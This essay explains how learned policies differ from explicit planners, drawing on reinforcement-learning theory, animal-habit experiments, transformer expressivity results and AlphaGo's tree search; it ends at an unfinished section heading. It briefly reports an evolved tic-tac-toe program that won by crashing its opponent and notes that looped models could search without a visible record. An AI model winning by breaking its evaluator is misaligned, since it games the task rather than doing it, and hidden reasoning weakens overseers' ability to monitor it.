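# Learned policies and explicit search: which strategies an AI can find

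## Learned responses and planning: the two ways to choose an action

An AI system that steers a robot, plays chess or writes software needs a way to choose its next action, and engineers can provide one in two broad ways. They can train a function, called a *learned policy*, that takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action almost at once. Or they can have the system predict where several courses of action would lead and compare them when a decision is due, which is called *planning* or *explicit search*. A common claim holds that learned policies can only repeat what training reinforced, whereas planners can compose strategies that nobody taught them. The claim matters to people who want AI to make discoveries, and also in AI safety, where one worry is that a system with a harmless goal might work out harmful ways of reaching it.

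Most of the vocabulary comes from *reinforcement learning*, the kind of machine learning in which a system acts by trial and error and receives a numerical score for the results. The score is the *reward*. The *state*, written s, is whatever information the system has about its situation at a given moment. A *policy* is any rule that assigns an action to each state, and textbooks stretch the word to cover rules that run a long search before they answer. A learned policy, in the narrower sense that makes a contrast with planning possible, is a trained function that answers directly:

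a = f(s)

Planning needs one more ingredient, a *world model*, which is whatever the system uses to predict the next state and the reward that follow from an action. It can be a set of rules that a programmer typed in, such as the rules of chess, or a neural network that learned to make predictions from experience. *Search* means generating several candidate plans, running each through the world model and picking by the results. For plans of n actions, with r̂ standing for a predicted reward, the planner computes

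(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = argmax [ r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂ₙ ]

where "argmax" means the sequence of actions that makes the sum in the brackets largest. Reinforcement learning without a separate world model for planning is *model-free*, and reinforcement learning with one is *model-based*.

Training a policy also involves maximization. The function f contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training tunes them until the actions f outputs earn a high reward on average across the training situations. Training searches for good parameters before the system is used, while a planner searches for a good plan for a particular situation once it arises.

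### A locked door and a key

In this example, a robot on a floor of square tiles can move one tile forward, left or right without turning, and its battery lasts for three moves. The charger is in a small room two tiles ahead and one to the right, and the room's only door is on the near side. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and nothing for anything else. Throughout training, the door was open and the robot took the same route every time: forward, right, forward. Then somebody locks the door. A key lies on the tile just to the right of the starting point, where the robot has never been. The robot picks up whatever it rolls over, and once it has the key, it can open the door by driving into it.

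The learned policy outputs "forward" at the start, "right" on the next tile and "forward" at the door, so the robot ends its three moves against the locked door. Nothing in training led f to treat a locked door differently from an open one. This failure reflects the robot's training more than a limit of policies in general. If the engineers had trained f in hundreds of buildings, some with locks and keys, it might well output "right" as its first move in a building it had never seen. A large part of the dispute is about how far a trained function generalizes beyond its training.

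A planner facing the same door has three options at each of three steps, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. It runs all of them through its world model. "Forward, right, forward" ends at the lock and scores 0. "Forward, forward, right" runs into the side wall of the charging room. Only "right, forward, forward" crosses the key's tile, opens the door and scores 1, so the planner picks it. The key carries no reward, and no programmer listed it as a goal. The robot fetches it only because the charger is on the other side of the door. The key is an *instrumental subgoal*, something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal.

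If the world model lacks the fact that keys open doors, right, forward, forward ends at the lock in simulation as well, all 27 plans score 0, and the planner has no reason to prefer any of them. If it breaks ties in favour of whatever worked before, it drives the old route and stops where the policy did. A robot that has never touched a key may well lack this fact if it has to learn its world model from experience. So training limits the planner too, through what the world model contains.

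Planning also takes more computation. For this one decision, the planner simulates 3 first moves, 9 second moves and 27 third moves, 39 in all, while the policy evaluates f once per move. The gap grows quickly with the number of steps planned. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people think ahead, gives the general formula: K options at each of N steps make K to the power N sequences. With three options, ten steps give 59,049 plans and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion. Practical planners therefore examine only part of the tree of possibilities and need a way to choose which part.

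According to *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), planning at the moment of decision helps most when the policy is flawed but the world model is accurate. The planner then improves the policy's answer only in the system's current state. The robot with an intact world model is an example, because its policy is wrong about one door but its model is right about keys.

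### Direct and amortized optimization

In bookkeeping, to amortize a cost is to spread it over time. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, applies the word to computation. Many systems have to solve similar problems repeatedly, such as finding the best motor command for each position of a robot's joints. An amortized method trains a function to predict the solutions, so most of the computation happens during training and every later use benefits from it. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems that would take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. Amos treats learned policies as one instance of amortization. The tutorial also separates *fully amortized* models, which map a problem to an answer without evaluating the quantity being optimized, from *semi-amortized* models, which do evaluate it, usually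 over several rounds of improvement.

In 2022, Beren Millidge, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, brought this contrast into debates about advanced AI, calling it direct versus amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out a response to each situation by comparing possibilities against an objective, as the planner with its 27 plans does. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to solutions and then just evaluates the mapping. Millidge also asked what each would do with unlimited computing power. The direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortized one would end up with a perfect statistical picture of the solutions that its training data make likely. If the data contain nothing like the best solution, extra computing power would not help the amortized optimizer find it.

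Millidge inferred from this that a direct optimizer with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortized optimizer can depart from it only as far as its trained function generalizes. Millidge also drew conclusions about safety from this difference.

The argument is strongest for systems that learn from a fixed set of examples. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because a system that learns by trial and error produces its own examples, some of which can surprise everyone. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, an online essay about the dangers of general-purpose AI, therefore groups reinforcement learning with search and contrasts both with imitation of human text. It describes a student who used an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds programs by repeated variation and selection, to produce a player for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe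 on an unlimited board. The player requested moves absurdly far away, which crashed the opposing program, and won by default. Repeating that trick requires no planning. A policy that only repeats what training reinforced can therefore still do something no human showed it, because the discovery happened during training.

### Habits, goals and the devaluation test

Psychologists made a similar distinction much earlier, in experiments on animals. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) defines a *goal-directed* action as one that the animal chooses for the outcome it expects. A *habitual* action is triggered by a cue that was present when the action earned a reward, whatever the outcome is worth now. The two usually look the same. To tell them apart, experimenters train an action, make its outcome worthless, and watch whether the action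 continues. This last stage must run without any new reward or punishment, because otherwise even a purely habitual animal could learn from the new results and change its behaviour.

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, took the lever away, and gave the rats free pellets followed by an injection that made them sick. After three such sessions the rats refused the pellets. A day later they got the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. These rats pressed less than control rats from the start, even though pressing the lever had never made them sick. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets bring nausea. In a follow-up, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The same treatment sharply reduced pressing in the first group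 but had little effect in the second, which suggests that enough practice turned a planned action into a habit.

We can give the robot the same test by leaving the door open, unplugging the charger, and carrying the robot to it once so that it registers the dead socket. Back at the start, the learned policy still drives forward, right, forward, because nothing has changed the parameters of f on those tiles. The planner's world model now predicts a reward of 0 at the charger, so the planner stops favoring the old route without the robot first having to drive it and receive no reward. In a variation of the test, locking the door leaves the charger's reward unchanged but changes which moves lead to it.

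In 1929 Blodgett let rats wander through a maze with no food in it, and they appeared to learn little. When he put food in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start. Edward Tolman later took such results as evidence that animals build a "cognitive map" of their surroundings without reward. If that is right, a world model can hold facts learned without reward, and a planner can use them later. For example, a robot that had once rolled over a key by accident and seen a door open could use what it learned to plan.

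Psychology also gives grounds for caution about the test. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* supports it with two experiments, in which people whose learning looked more model-based were later more sensitive to devaluation, as the theory predicts. But de Wit and colleagues report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that five attempts to turn people's actions into habits through long practice all failed, so the shift that Adams saw in rats does not appear reliably in humans. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe trouble with another standard experiment, in which people make two choices in a row for money. Some researchers have argued that a clever enough model-free learner could make choices that look like planning. Others have shown that someone who plans with a mistaken picture of the task can look model-free. Likewise, the robot whose world model lacks the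 fact about keys is planning, but an onlooker would think it was acting out of habit.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for AI agents. The experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then makes the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. Both copies are then tested without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour alone to reveal little, because a network can solve such a simple task in many ways. It is more informative to silence the part of the network that links cue to response and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome again. This requires the experimenter to tell the agent's two components apart, which may not be possible.

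### Three meanings of "novel strategy"

People who argue about whether a policy can find a new strategy often mean different things by "new". The weakest meaning is a known response in a new setting. If the robot's building were painted blue, the correct moves would still be forward, right, forward, though the robot has never seen a blue wall. A stronger meaning is a new combination of known steps. The route through the key is an example, because the robot had moved right and forward many times but never in the order that route requires. The strongest meaning is a new kind of step, such as lifting the door off its hinges.

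*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematics problems for testing language models, uses a similar division, based on Margaret Boden's work on creativity. *Exploratory* generalization applies a known method to a harder case. For example, a model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and is tested on counting them inside a twelve-sided figure. *Compositional* generalization combines skills the model learned separately. The model might train on common factors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. *Transformative* generalization requires a different way of looking at the problem. In one case, the model learns to count words by listing cases, but the test problem is much easier to solve by counting everything and subtracting the excess.

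Explicit search has an advantage with new combinations of steps, because it works by generating combinations. It has no such advantage with new kinds of step. Taking the door off its hinges is not among the 27 plans, so a planner with those three moves will never consider it, however much it computes. But what counts as a new kind of step depends on how finely the actions are divided. If the robot's basic actions were tiny movements of a mechanical arm, removing a hinge would be one very long combination of them, among an astronomical number of useless ones. Similarly, every proof anyone will ever publish is a sequence of familiar characters, so a system that writes text could produce a proof that is both a new combination of characters and a new kind of step in the argument. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a search would reach a strategy in a reasonable time than whether the strategy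 is among the combinations it could generate.

### Where language models fit

Current arguments centre on *language models*, neural networks that learn to predict the next word across a large part of all published text. A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. One run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*, which has a fixed number of computing steps. Training on text alone produces a *base model*, which developers usually train further. A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. People call a language model an *agent* when it can also use software tools and act over many steps.

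A single forward pass of a language model has the form a = f(s), where the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) likewise describes a short correct answer as a cached result of work done in training, which takes little compute to produce, and calls reasoning at the time of use "un-amortized". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) classifies language models as slow and deliberate, and reserves "fast" for models that decide in one pass. The classifications differ because the first is about a short direct answer and the second is about a whole sequence of tokens.

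A model in the robot's place could search for a plan within a long chain of thought. It could write down a plan and the state that each move leads to, notice the locked door, and try another plan. *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?* considers this plausible for large enough systems but inefficient, partly because the model may have to spell out every intermediate state in words. The model would also need a world model in its parameters, and there is evidence for something like one. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer relationships they had not been told. The models mostly stored links between pairs of things and chained them together later, without building one overall map. But having such knowledge and using it to compare plans are separate abilities, so a language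 model could correctly answer that keys open doors and still drive into a locked one.

### The claim, and the trouble with hybrids

The claim to be tested is that a learned policy can only repeat what training reinforced, whereas a planner can compose strategies that training never rewarded. Most of the interesting systems combine the two, which makes the claim harder to check. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a "plan-until-habit" scheme for human thought, in which a person searches a few steps ahead and then relies on habitual estimates of how good the resulting positions are. Strong game programs do something similar, using a learned policy to suggest moves to a tree search.

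In a mixture like that, a success or failure that seems to come from one part may be due to the other. Suppose the robot's planner has time to simulate only five of the 27 plans and lets the learned policy choose which five. In the policy's training, moving right at the start never led to a reward, so the policy gives that move a tiny *prior*, the probability it assigns before any search. The planner may then never simulate the plan with the key, in which case it fails because of the policy. A policy can also succeed because of a planner. Engineers can run a slow planner many times and train a policy on its choices, after which the policy fetches the key in one quick response, without searching.

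Training can also produce something like a planner without anyone building one in. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) describes a game-playing agent made of standard network parts, with no world model supplied, that made good use of extra thinking time and coped with arrangements it had not met before. If a trained network does carry out a search in its internal computation, that is *learned search*, and the formula a = f(s) still describes the system correctly from the outside. In the discussion under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post that links the psychologists' distinction to AI, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that powerful model-free game players already seemed fairly goal-directed. Shah saw a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directedness rather than two separate categories. The post recalls the example of two tic-tac-toe players that play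 every game identically, although one calculates the best move from the rules and the other looks it up in a giant table.

Watching a hybrid system play is not enough to tell whether its learned policy or its search found a strategy. With a game program, researchers can switch off the search and test the policy alone. A reasoning model has no separate search program to switch off, so they have to examine its network, its written reasoning and the training that produced both.

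## What theory says each method can and cannot find

The claim that a learned policy can only repeat what training reinforced comes from the way reinforcement learning adjusts a policy. Most training of this kind follows some version of the *policy gradient*:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s. J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns with those parameters. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of parameter change that increases the quantity after it fastest. So ∇ log π(a | s) is the change that makes action a more likely in state s, and R, the reward that followed, sets the size of the change. E is an average over what happens when the policy acts. Engineers estimate it by letting the policy act many times, and an action that never comes up in those attempts adds nothing to the estimate.

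Practical methods usually replace R with a measure of how much better an attempt did than comparable attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes how GRPO, a method for training reasoning models, does this. The model samples a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answer gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is 0 and the rewards don't change the model.

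Suppose the robot from the earlier example keeps training after someone locks the door. If its policy takes the route past the key once in 1,000 attempts, it will need about 1,000 attempts to reach the charger for the first time. The update then makes that route a little more likely, so the next success tends to come sooner. If the policy gives the route a probability of exactly zero, the robot will never reach the charger.

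### The support argument

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, turn this observation into a theorem about reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. A model's *support* on a problem is the set of correct answers that it gives a probability above zero. According to the theorem, training can never add an answer to the base model's support. The proof starts with the base model before any training, when a correct answer outside its support has zero probability. The model never samples that answer, so the answer contributes nothing to the gradient, and Wu and colleagues conclude that its probability is still zero after the first update. They apply the same reasoning to every later update.

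Language models almost never meet the theorem's condition. Their last step, the *softmax*, turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is always positive. Every possible text therefore has some chance of appearing, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. This also weakens their corollary that, with unlimited samples, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's. If the base model produces a correct answer once in a million attempts, its pass@k approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, so the corollary doesn't meaningfully limit the trained model.

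Another of their results shows how much room the support argument leaves. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal outcome is

π*(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · e^(βR)

where q(y | x) is the base model's probability of giving answer y to problem x, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Every correct answer's probability is multiplied by e^β, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the correct answers have a combined probability of one in a million under the base model. With β = 14 the multiplier is about 1.2 million, and the ideal trained model answers correctly 55% of the time. Its support is the same as before, but anyone using the model would say that it had gained an ability. The formula describes an end point, however, and the model still has to stumble on correct answers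 during training to get there.

Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second theorem, for answers that are merely very unlikely. They choose a threshold ε, below which an answer is too rare to be sampled in training, and argue that an answer that starts below ε stays there. Penalties for wrong answers can still raise its probability indirectly, but by a factor of at most e^(2ηTK), where η is the learning rate (the size of each update), T the number of tokens in the answer and K the number of updates. Because this factor is finite, they treat a negligible probability multiplied by it as still negligible. That does not follow for realistic lengths. With η = 0.001, a 1,000-token answer and 1,000 updates, the factor is e^2000, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out.

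The theorem is also difficult to apply to strategies because it defines an answer as an exact sequence of tokens. A model that gives each token of a 1,000-token text a probability of 0.9 produces that exact text less than once in 10^45 attempts, so nearly every long text falls below any usable threshold, including the texts the model typically writes. Finding a strategy depends on the combined probability of all the texts that carry it out, which can be large even when each text is extremely unlikely.

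The proof's weakest step is the inference from "never sampled" to "unchanged". It would be sound if the model stored a separate adjustable number for each answer to each problem. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update on one problem changes its behaviour on others. Suppose a single parameter w controls whether a robot heads for a key it can see, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) in every building. At w = −7, it does so about once in 1,100 attempts. If training in one building raises w to 2, the probability rises to 88% in every building, including those the robot has never entered. The claim that a policy can only repeat what training reinforced is therefore false if taken literally. But the changes in other buildings aren't guaranteed to be helpful. If keys there set off an alarm, the same update makes the robot more likely to set it off.

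The argument still shows that reinforcement learning can find a new strategy only if some step toward it occurs often enough for rewards to reinforce it, in the same problem or a related one. Experiments on how far training takes language models beyond their base models have given conflicting results.

### Six steps at one in ten

A strategy can be very unlikely just because it has many parts. Suppose a solution takes six steps, and the policy gives the right option a probability of one in ten at each step. It then gets all six right with probability (1/10)⁶, or about once in a million samples. An exhaustive search over ten options at each step must cover the same number of complete plans. If the only test is whether a finished plan works, search has almost no advantage over sampling repeatedly from the policy.

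Now suppose each step can be checked as soon as it is taken. The policy needs about ten tries to find the right first step, keeps it, needs about ten more for the second, and finishes after roughly 60. A search that never repeats an option needs at most 60. In both cases the number of tries falls by a factor of more than 16,000, entirely because unfinished plans can be checked. If plans can be checked only at the halfway point and at the end, each half takes about 1,000 tries, for a total of about 2,000.

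How much work a search must do depends on how often its judge of unfinished plans makes mistakes. Suppose a search keeps every partial plan its judge accepts. The judge always accepts the right step but sometimes also accepts a wrong one, which can never lead to the solution. If it accepts one in ten wrong steps, the search needs about 195 judgements to cover all six levels. If it accepts half of them, the search needs about 44,000. A planner whose judge is a trained network, as in many game programs, therefore gets much of its advantage from training.

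It is usually easier to find a test for whether a step is *allowed* than for whether it makes progress. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal but not which are good, and a proof checker can confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones but not that the proof is getting closer to its goal. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives an example in which checking partial solutions barely helps. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can merge small groups of mutual friends into larger ones and check each group immediately, but nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

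The example is one of tens of thousands of problems linked so that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects a proof before long that there is none, while Computational Complexity advises readers not to wait for AI to settle the question soon. A proof that no fast method exists would limit learned policies as much as planners, but some methods could still work well on the cases people care about.

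Training can also make a long combination of steps likely without ever sampling or rewarding the whole combination. Suppose the policy practises on short problems, each of which needs only one of the six steps. It answers correctly about once in ten attempts, so rewards are frequent. If this practice raises each step's probability from one in ten to one half, all six succeed once in 64 attempts rather than once in a million. At nine in ten, they succeed 53% of the time. This calculation assumes that each step stays as likely in the long problem as in the short ones, and no formula can establish in advance whether the policy will generalize this way.

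GRPO favours this kind of piecemeal learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, some technical details aside, it strengthens any feature, even a single step, that is more common among the successful answers to a problem than among the failed ones. It weakens a useless step that happened to be in one successful answer if that step appears more often in the failures.

### What holds planners back

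The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a much faster computer can search only slightly longer plans. With ten options per step, a computer ten times as fast can look one step further ahead in the same time.

The world model's mistakes also compound. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong prediction spoils the rest, a 20-step prediction is right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it is right 82% of the time. Planners can limit these errors by carrying out only the first action of a plan, observing the result and planning again, but that doesn't help if the first action was already a mistake.

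Comparing more plans can make errors in the world model more harmful. Suppose one plan in a million works, and the model wrongly predicts success for one failing plan in 10,000. A planner that simulates a million plans will find about 101 that look successful, but about 100 of them are model errors, so picking one at random will fail about 99% of the time. A policy that trains by acting in the real environment avoids this problem because its rewards come from what actually happened, but its mistakes during training also happen in the real environment.

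A planner also can't find plans that depend on something its model leaves out. A robot with a mechanical arm can plan to take the door off its hinges only if its world model predicts what the arm does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes both models that predict observations directly and *latent-space* models, which work with a compressed summary of the situation. Using a summary means prediction takes less computation, but if the summary omits the hinges, the planner can't find a plan that involves removing them, however long it searches.

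### What one forward pass can compute

If a trained network could carry out a search by itself, policies and planners would differ much less. How much it can search depends partly on how many computing steps it can take. Today's language models are mostly *transformers*, networks in which a fixed stack of layers processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. A longer text requires more parallel work but still passes through the same number of layers.

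Theorists compare such networks with *threshold circuits*, in which each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses earlier proofs to show that circuits of this kind can imitate a transformer with a fixed number of layers to within a tiny error. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

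This matters for planning because of *graph connectivity*, the problem of deciding whether a list of places and the links between them contains a route from A to B. One method marks every place that can be reached in one move, then in two, and so on, and it needs more rounds as the map grows. *Let Me Think!* gives connectivity as a task that a transformer probably can't solve directly in one pass on maps of every size. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ circuits can't solve it, but theorists assume they can't, much as they assume that TC⁰ is weaker than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in *polynomial time* (within a number of steps like n² or n³ for an input of length n). AI systems have recently proved several results of this general type, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but Aaronson doesn't list a separation of TC⁰ from P among them.

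The limit applies to problems that grow while the network stays the same size, so a network with many layers could still search a small map. The robot's 27 plans are three steps deep, and a wide enough network could simulate all of them in parallel and pick the best in one forward pass. A fixed number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another much more than it limits how many alternatives the network can compare.

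A chain of thought gets around the limit by feeding the network's output back in. For example, if a ball is under one of five cups and the cups are swapped many times, a model can find the ball by writing down the order of the cups after each swap and reading it before working out the next. Each line takes only a small computation, and the text serves as memory between forward passes.

How much this adds depends on the length of the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out several cases, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* collects these and later results. For an input of n tokens, they come to roughly the following:

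| Length of the chain | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Problems inside TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | Little more than without a chain |
| About n tokens | Any task that needs one pass over the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as following the cups, but nothing that takes an ordinary computer more than about n² steps |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |
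| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

These results assume idealized networks. Several of them, including the exact match with P, use a simplified form of *attention*, the operation that combines information from different tokens, and let the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the input. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues (2024) keep the precision fixed and instead let the list of numbers that represents each token grow with log n. With a chain whose length is a power of n, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in P/poly, a class that allows a different circuit for each input length. The chain needs about as many tokens as the circuit has gates. For networks whose precision grows with log n, the conclusion that a chain lets them solve more problems again depends on an unproved assumption,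 that TC⁰ is smaller than P/poly.

A transformer can also get more steps without writing text if it is *looped*, meaning that it runs the same layers repeatedly before producing any output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports earlier proofs that looped transformers can perform any polynomial-time computation, and that they need no more loops than a chain of thought needs tokens, as long as the chain involves no random choices. Such a model could search at length without leaving a written record.

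In principle, a reasoning model can run any search program that finishes within the length of its chain of thought. But Merrill and Sabharwal note that their results cover what a transformer can express, not what it can learn. Training may never reach the parameter settings that make a transformer follow a search procedure flawlessly.

### When a policy must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, even if nobody built one in. Such a policy therefore shares the planner's other apparent advantage.

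The theorem is about an agent that takes in a goal along with everything that has happened so far and outputs an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as picking up the key, then opening the door, then reaching the charger, and the number of subgoals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or else fetching an engineer. Richens and colleagues call an agent competent if, for every goal up to some depth n,

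P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible policy succeeds)

This is a *regret bound*, a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best achievable result. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal where the best policy succeeds 80% of the time. The definition applies regardless of how engineers trained the agent or how it works internally.

From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The estimate P̂ has an error of at most

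|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. At depth 2 the bound is 0.75, which is too large to be useful. Even a poor agent reveals a lot if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9 and a depth of 1,001, the error is again at most about 0.07. Rare events can still be missed, because an error that is small in absolute terms may be many times larger than a tiny probability.

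To recover the model, an observer asks the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot sometimes slips on a wet tile, and the observer wants to know how often driving forward from that tile works. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet by winning either bet. Before trying the move 100 times, the robot must turn left to bet on at most k successes or right to bet on more than k. A competent robot picks the bet that is more likely to win. The observer repeats the question with different values of k, and if the robot's choice switches around k = 70, the move works about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of how the environment behaves, without the observer having to look inside the robot.

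The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change over time, that the agent can see the full state, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption fails if, for example, a robot can break its only key. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that break the competence condition, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the goal depth n that the agents could handle increased. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and narrows the range of goals they must handle. It also notes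 an exception. If all states look the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it.

Agents with only immediate goals are another kind of exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal at goals it must reach with its next action, but has no competence at longer-term goals, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. The same action can be best under many different probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to have learned them. The theorem also doesn't cover the robot's original policy, because that policy takes no goal as input and learned only one route.

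Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem does not rule out training a general agent by model-free reinforcement learning, but it implies that the resulting policy would hold the information that a world model would contain. Any advantage a planner has over a policy this competent therefore cannot be that only the planner has information about how the world works. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular training method will produce such a policy.

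The theorem also doesn't show that the policy searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a printed table could list, for every pair of towns in a country, the next town on the shortest route. A patient person could reconstruct much of the road map from this table, but a driver who follows it just looks up one entry after another and never compares two routes. Similarly, an agent with an enormous table of goals, situations and actions could pass every test in the theorem by looking up each action, and the observer would do all the work of turning the table into a model.

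## Game programs tested with search on and off

Board games allow a direct test of how much search adds to a learned policy, because the same network can play with and without search. Many of the strongest Go and chess programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a simple version of it in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs a prior for every move and a value for the position, between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps, and each repetition is called a *simulation*.

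1. *Select.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing a move at each position by the formula below, until it reaches a position it has not examined yet.
2. *Expand.* It adds that position to the tree and stores the network's prior for each legal move there.
3. *Evaluate.* It takes the network's value for the new position as an estimate of how the game would end from there.
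4. *Back up.* It returns along the path it followed, adds one to the visit count of every move on the path, and updates each move's average value.

In the select step, the program takes the move a that has the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found after move a in position s, and P(s, a) is the move's prior. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have gone through the move, ΣN is the total for all moves in that position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term favours moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as the move's visits increase, so Q matters more. In a competitive game, the program plays the move with the most visits after searching. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing fast, partly random games from it to the end.

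### How long an unlikely move has to wait

Suppose a position has only two moves, A with a prior of 0.99 and B with a prior of 0.01, whose values stay equal. After n simulations, all through A, the second term is 0.99c√n/(1 + n) for A and 0.01c√n for B. B's term is larger once 1 + n exceeds 99, so the program first tries B after about 100 simulations. If B's prior is 0.0001, that takes about 10,000 simulations.

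How soon a search tries an unlikely move, B, depends heavily on the average value of the likely move, A. AlphaGo Zero gives an untried move a value of 0. With c = 1 and a prior of 0.0001 for B, the search first tries B after about a million simulations if A's average value is 0.1, but after only about 100 if it is −0.1. A search therefore tries unlikely moves mainly when the likely ones lead to bad positions.

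The best-known unlikely move came in the March 2016 match between AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, and the champion Lee Sedol. Google put the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at one in 10,000. That figure is also an estimate of the move's prior, because AlphaGo's policy network was first trained to predict human experts' moves, and the search used a network of this kind to concentrate on probable moves. If all moves had equal estimated values, AlphaGo would have first tried this one after about 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero later ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds on one machine. At that speed, 10,000 simulations take 2.5 seconds, and each player in the match had two hours.

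AlphaGo's policy gave move 37 such a low prior that always playing the most probable move would have produced a different one. The prior also added almost nothing to the move's score in the search formula, so move 37 could collect the most visits only if the positions after it were evaluated as better than those after other moves. The search depended on training for that evaluation, which came partly from a value network that had learned to predict winners from games AlphaGo played against itself.

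*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) presents move 37 as a sign that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. People also come up with moves this unlikely. Google gave odds of one in 10,000 both for move 37 and for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won.

### The same network without its search

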